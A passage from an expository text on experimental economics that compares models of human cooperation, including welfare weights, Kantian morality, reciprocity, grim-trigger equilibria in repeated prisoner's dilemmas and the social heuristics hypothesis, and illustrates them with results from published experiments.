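A κ of 0.10 is small. By itself, it would lead someone to cooperate in a simultaneous cost-benefit game only if the benefit were at least ten times the cost. The estimate also depends on an assumption about risk, and it doubles to about 0.20 if people value extra money less the more they have.

The estimates of e conflict with the welfare-weight model and with part of the evidence for it. Someone who puts a positive weight on a richer person's money would have a negative e, and neither group does. Yet Bruhin and colleagues found such a weight in nine out of ten people. The difference may arise partly because people in a game see one another as opponents, as Fehr and colleagues suggested, and partly because the formula here counts some helpful choices as Kantian morality that Bruhin and colleagues would attribute to altruism.

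To test the models on new choices, van Leeuwen and Alger estimated each person's parameters from 17 games and predicted that person's choices in the eighteenth. Random guessing would be right 20.8 per cent of the time.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | 48.8% |
| Dislike of being ahead and behind | 55.2% |
| The same, with Kantian morality | 55.5% |
| The same, with reciprocity | 59.1% |
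| The same, with both | 58.8% |

Self-interest does fairly well, and concern about relative payoffs improves on it by about six points. Kantian morality barely improves the prediction of new choices, though it improves the fit to old ones about as much as reciprocity does. Reciprocity adds four points, but its estimates imply that one group of about 40 per cent minded being behind *less* after an unkind move, the opposite of reciprocity. The extra parameters may therefore be capturing some other regularity in how these people played.

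### Why selfish players cooperate in repeated games

Reciprocity between two people who keep meeting needs no concern for others at all. Let δ be the chance that the game continues for another round with the same partner. In the *grim trigger* strategy, a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. If both players use it, each earns R in every round, and the expected total is

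R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now earns T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the example game, with payoffs of 20, 15, 5 and 0 cents, a selfish player cooperates if the chance of another round, δ, is at least 1/3. In the cost-benefit notation, the condition is δ ≥ c/b, the same threshold as for the welfare weight α. The thresholds also match in the public goods game, where full contributors who stop contributing for good after any defection need a δ of at least (1 − γ)/(γ(N − 1)). A person who cares about total welfare and a selfish person who expects future rounds therefore respond to costs, benefits and group size in the same way.

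The two motives also add up. Against a grim-trigger partner, a player with a welfare weight α below c/b cooperates if

δ ≥ (c − αb)/(b − αc).

In the example game, a weight of 0.2 on total welfare is too low for cooperation in a single meeting, but it lowers the minimum chance of another round that sustains cooperation from 1/3 to 1/7.

Repetition makes cooperation possible without making it certain, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever δ is. A selfish player has to judge how likely the other is to cooperate. Suppose she thinks the other uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Using grim trigger herself then pays if

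p ≥ c(1 − δ)/(δ(b − c)).

In the example game, p must be at least 1/2 when the chance of another round is 1/2, and at least 1/6 when it is 3/4.

### What happens in repeated experiments

For *Predicting Human Cooperation*, Nay and Vorobeychik (2016) assembled 168,386 decisions from 30 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Six versions come from an experiment by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, who varied the reward R and the chance δ of another round. The table also gives the lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium and the approximate belief p at which grim trigger becomes worthwhile, both calculated from the payoffs.

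| Lowest δ for cooperation | Actual chance of another round | Belief p needed | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.50 | never pays | 10% |
| 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 18% |
| 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 59% |
| 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 35% |
| 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 76% |

Cooperation was rare when it could not be an equilibrium, and still rare when it was an equilibrium that required a lot of trust. It became common only where the required belief that the other player would cooperate was 0.3 or less, so that grim trigger was the better choice even for a selfish player who thought the other would probably defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette reached the same conclusion from a wider set of experiments in their 2018 survey. They found that players cooperate more when cooperation is an equilibrium, but that this alone is not enough to make cooperation common.

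Cooperation also depends on whether players know when the game will end. In an earlier experiment by Dal Bó, some pairs played a fixed number of rounds and others played an uncertain number with the same average. If the last round is known, selfish players defect in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. With two rounds, cooperation was 12 and 13 per cent when the end was known, against 23 and 31 per cent when it was uncertain. With four rounds, it was 24 and 25 per cent against 35 and 36 per cent. Someone who cooperated only out of concern for the partner's earnings would have no reason to cooperate less when the end was known.

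Self-interest with correct beliefs does not explain why players still cooperate in games with a known end. Cooperation reached 60 per cent in one ten-round game in Nay and Vorobeychik's data. A selfish player might cooperate early on if she thinks her partner could be someone who always returns cooperation, and might pretend to be such a person herself. In *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) prevented such pretence by showing first movers how their partners had behaved in an earlier experiment. Cooperation rose, and although a cooperative record increased trust, a bad record did not reduce it.

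Anna Dreber, Drew Fudenberg and David Rand asked in 2014 whether generous people cooperate more in repeated games. They compared giving in a dictator game with play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which moves were sometimes changed by random error. Generous people cooperated more only when cooperation was not an equilibrium. This is what one would expect if selfish people also cooperate when it is in their interest.

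Nay and Vorobeychik's own model contains no motives. One equation predicts the first move from the payoffs, the chance of another round and similar features of the game. A second, for later rounds, adds what both players did in the previous round. The model correctly predicts 86 per cent of decisions in games left out of the estimation. This accuracy shows how regular behaviour in these games is, but a selfish player using grim trigger and a conditional cooperator who enjoys returning kindness would both produce that regularity.

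### Habits from repeated life

David Rand and colleagues developed the *social heuristics hypothesis*, the idea that players bring habits from daily life into the laboratory. In their account, selfish people learn from repeated dealings that cooperation is usually in their interest, and they mistakenly follow this intuition in a one-shot game unless they stop to think.

If, as this hypothesis holds, people behave as if they might meet again, one-shot cooperation will rise with b/c just as it does under a welfare weight. The hypothesis also explains conditional cooperation, which a fixed weight does not, since returning cooperation and withholding it from defectors is a good habit in repeated dealings. But unlike the preference theories, it predicts that people who have time to think will cooperate less.

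Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, ran one-shot public goods games in groups of four, with 3,653 participants in total. Some had to decide quickly and others had to wait at least ten seconds before deciding. In the *provision* version, each player could contribute up to 10 tokens to a common fund. In the *maintenance* version, the fund already held 40 tokens and each player could withdraw up to 10. The payoffs were the same in both versions.

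With a ten-second limit, hurried players left or put an average of 6.31 tokens in the fund, and players who had to wait averaged 6.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers cut the limit to five seconds, hurried players contributed 6.20 tokens and the others 6.50, so time to think slightly increased cooperation. The whole effect came from the maintenance game, where hurried players took more for themselves. In the provision game, time made no difference to the average contribution.

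One result did favour the hypothesis. In the provision game with the five-second limit, 0.8 per cent of hurried players contributed nothing, compared with 4.8 per cent of those who waited. But Isler and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and there was no such difference in the first study.

Ten seconds of thought may be too little to break a lifelong habit, so the time limits do not rule out every version of the idea. A better test is whether people still cooperate when they know it costs them money. Many players misunderstood the game, as only 44 per cent in the provision game and 62 per cent in the maintenance game correctly identified the choice that would earn them the most. But across both versions, players who identified it contributed an average of 6.13 tokens, compared with 6.61 for those who did not. Isler and colleagues conclude that most one-shot cooperation comes from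 *strong reciprocity*, a willingness to cooperate at a cost to oneself if one expects others to cooperate too. They found that players' stated preferences for conditional cooperation, combined with their beliefs about the others, predicted the high contributions in both versions.
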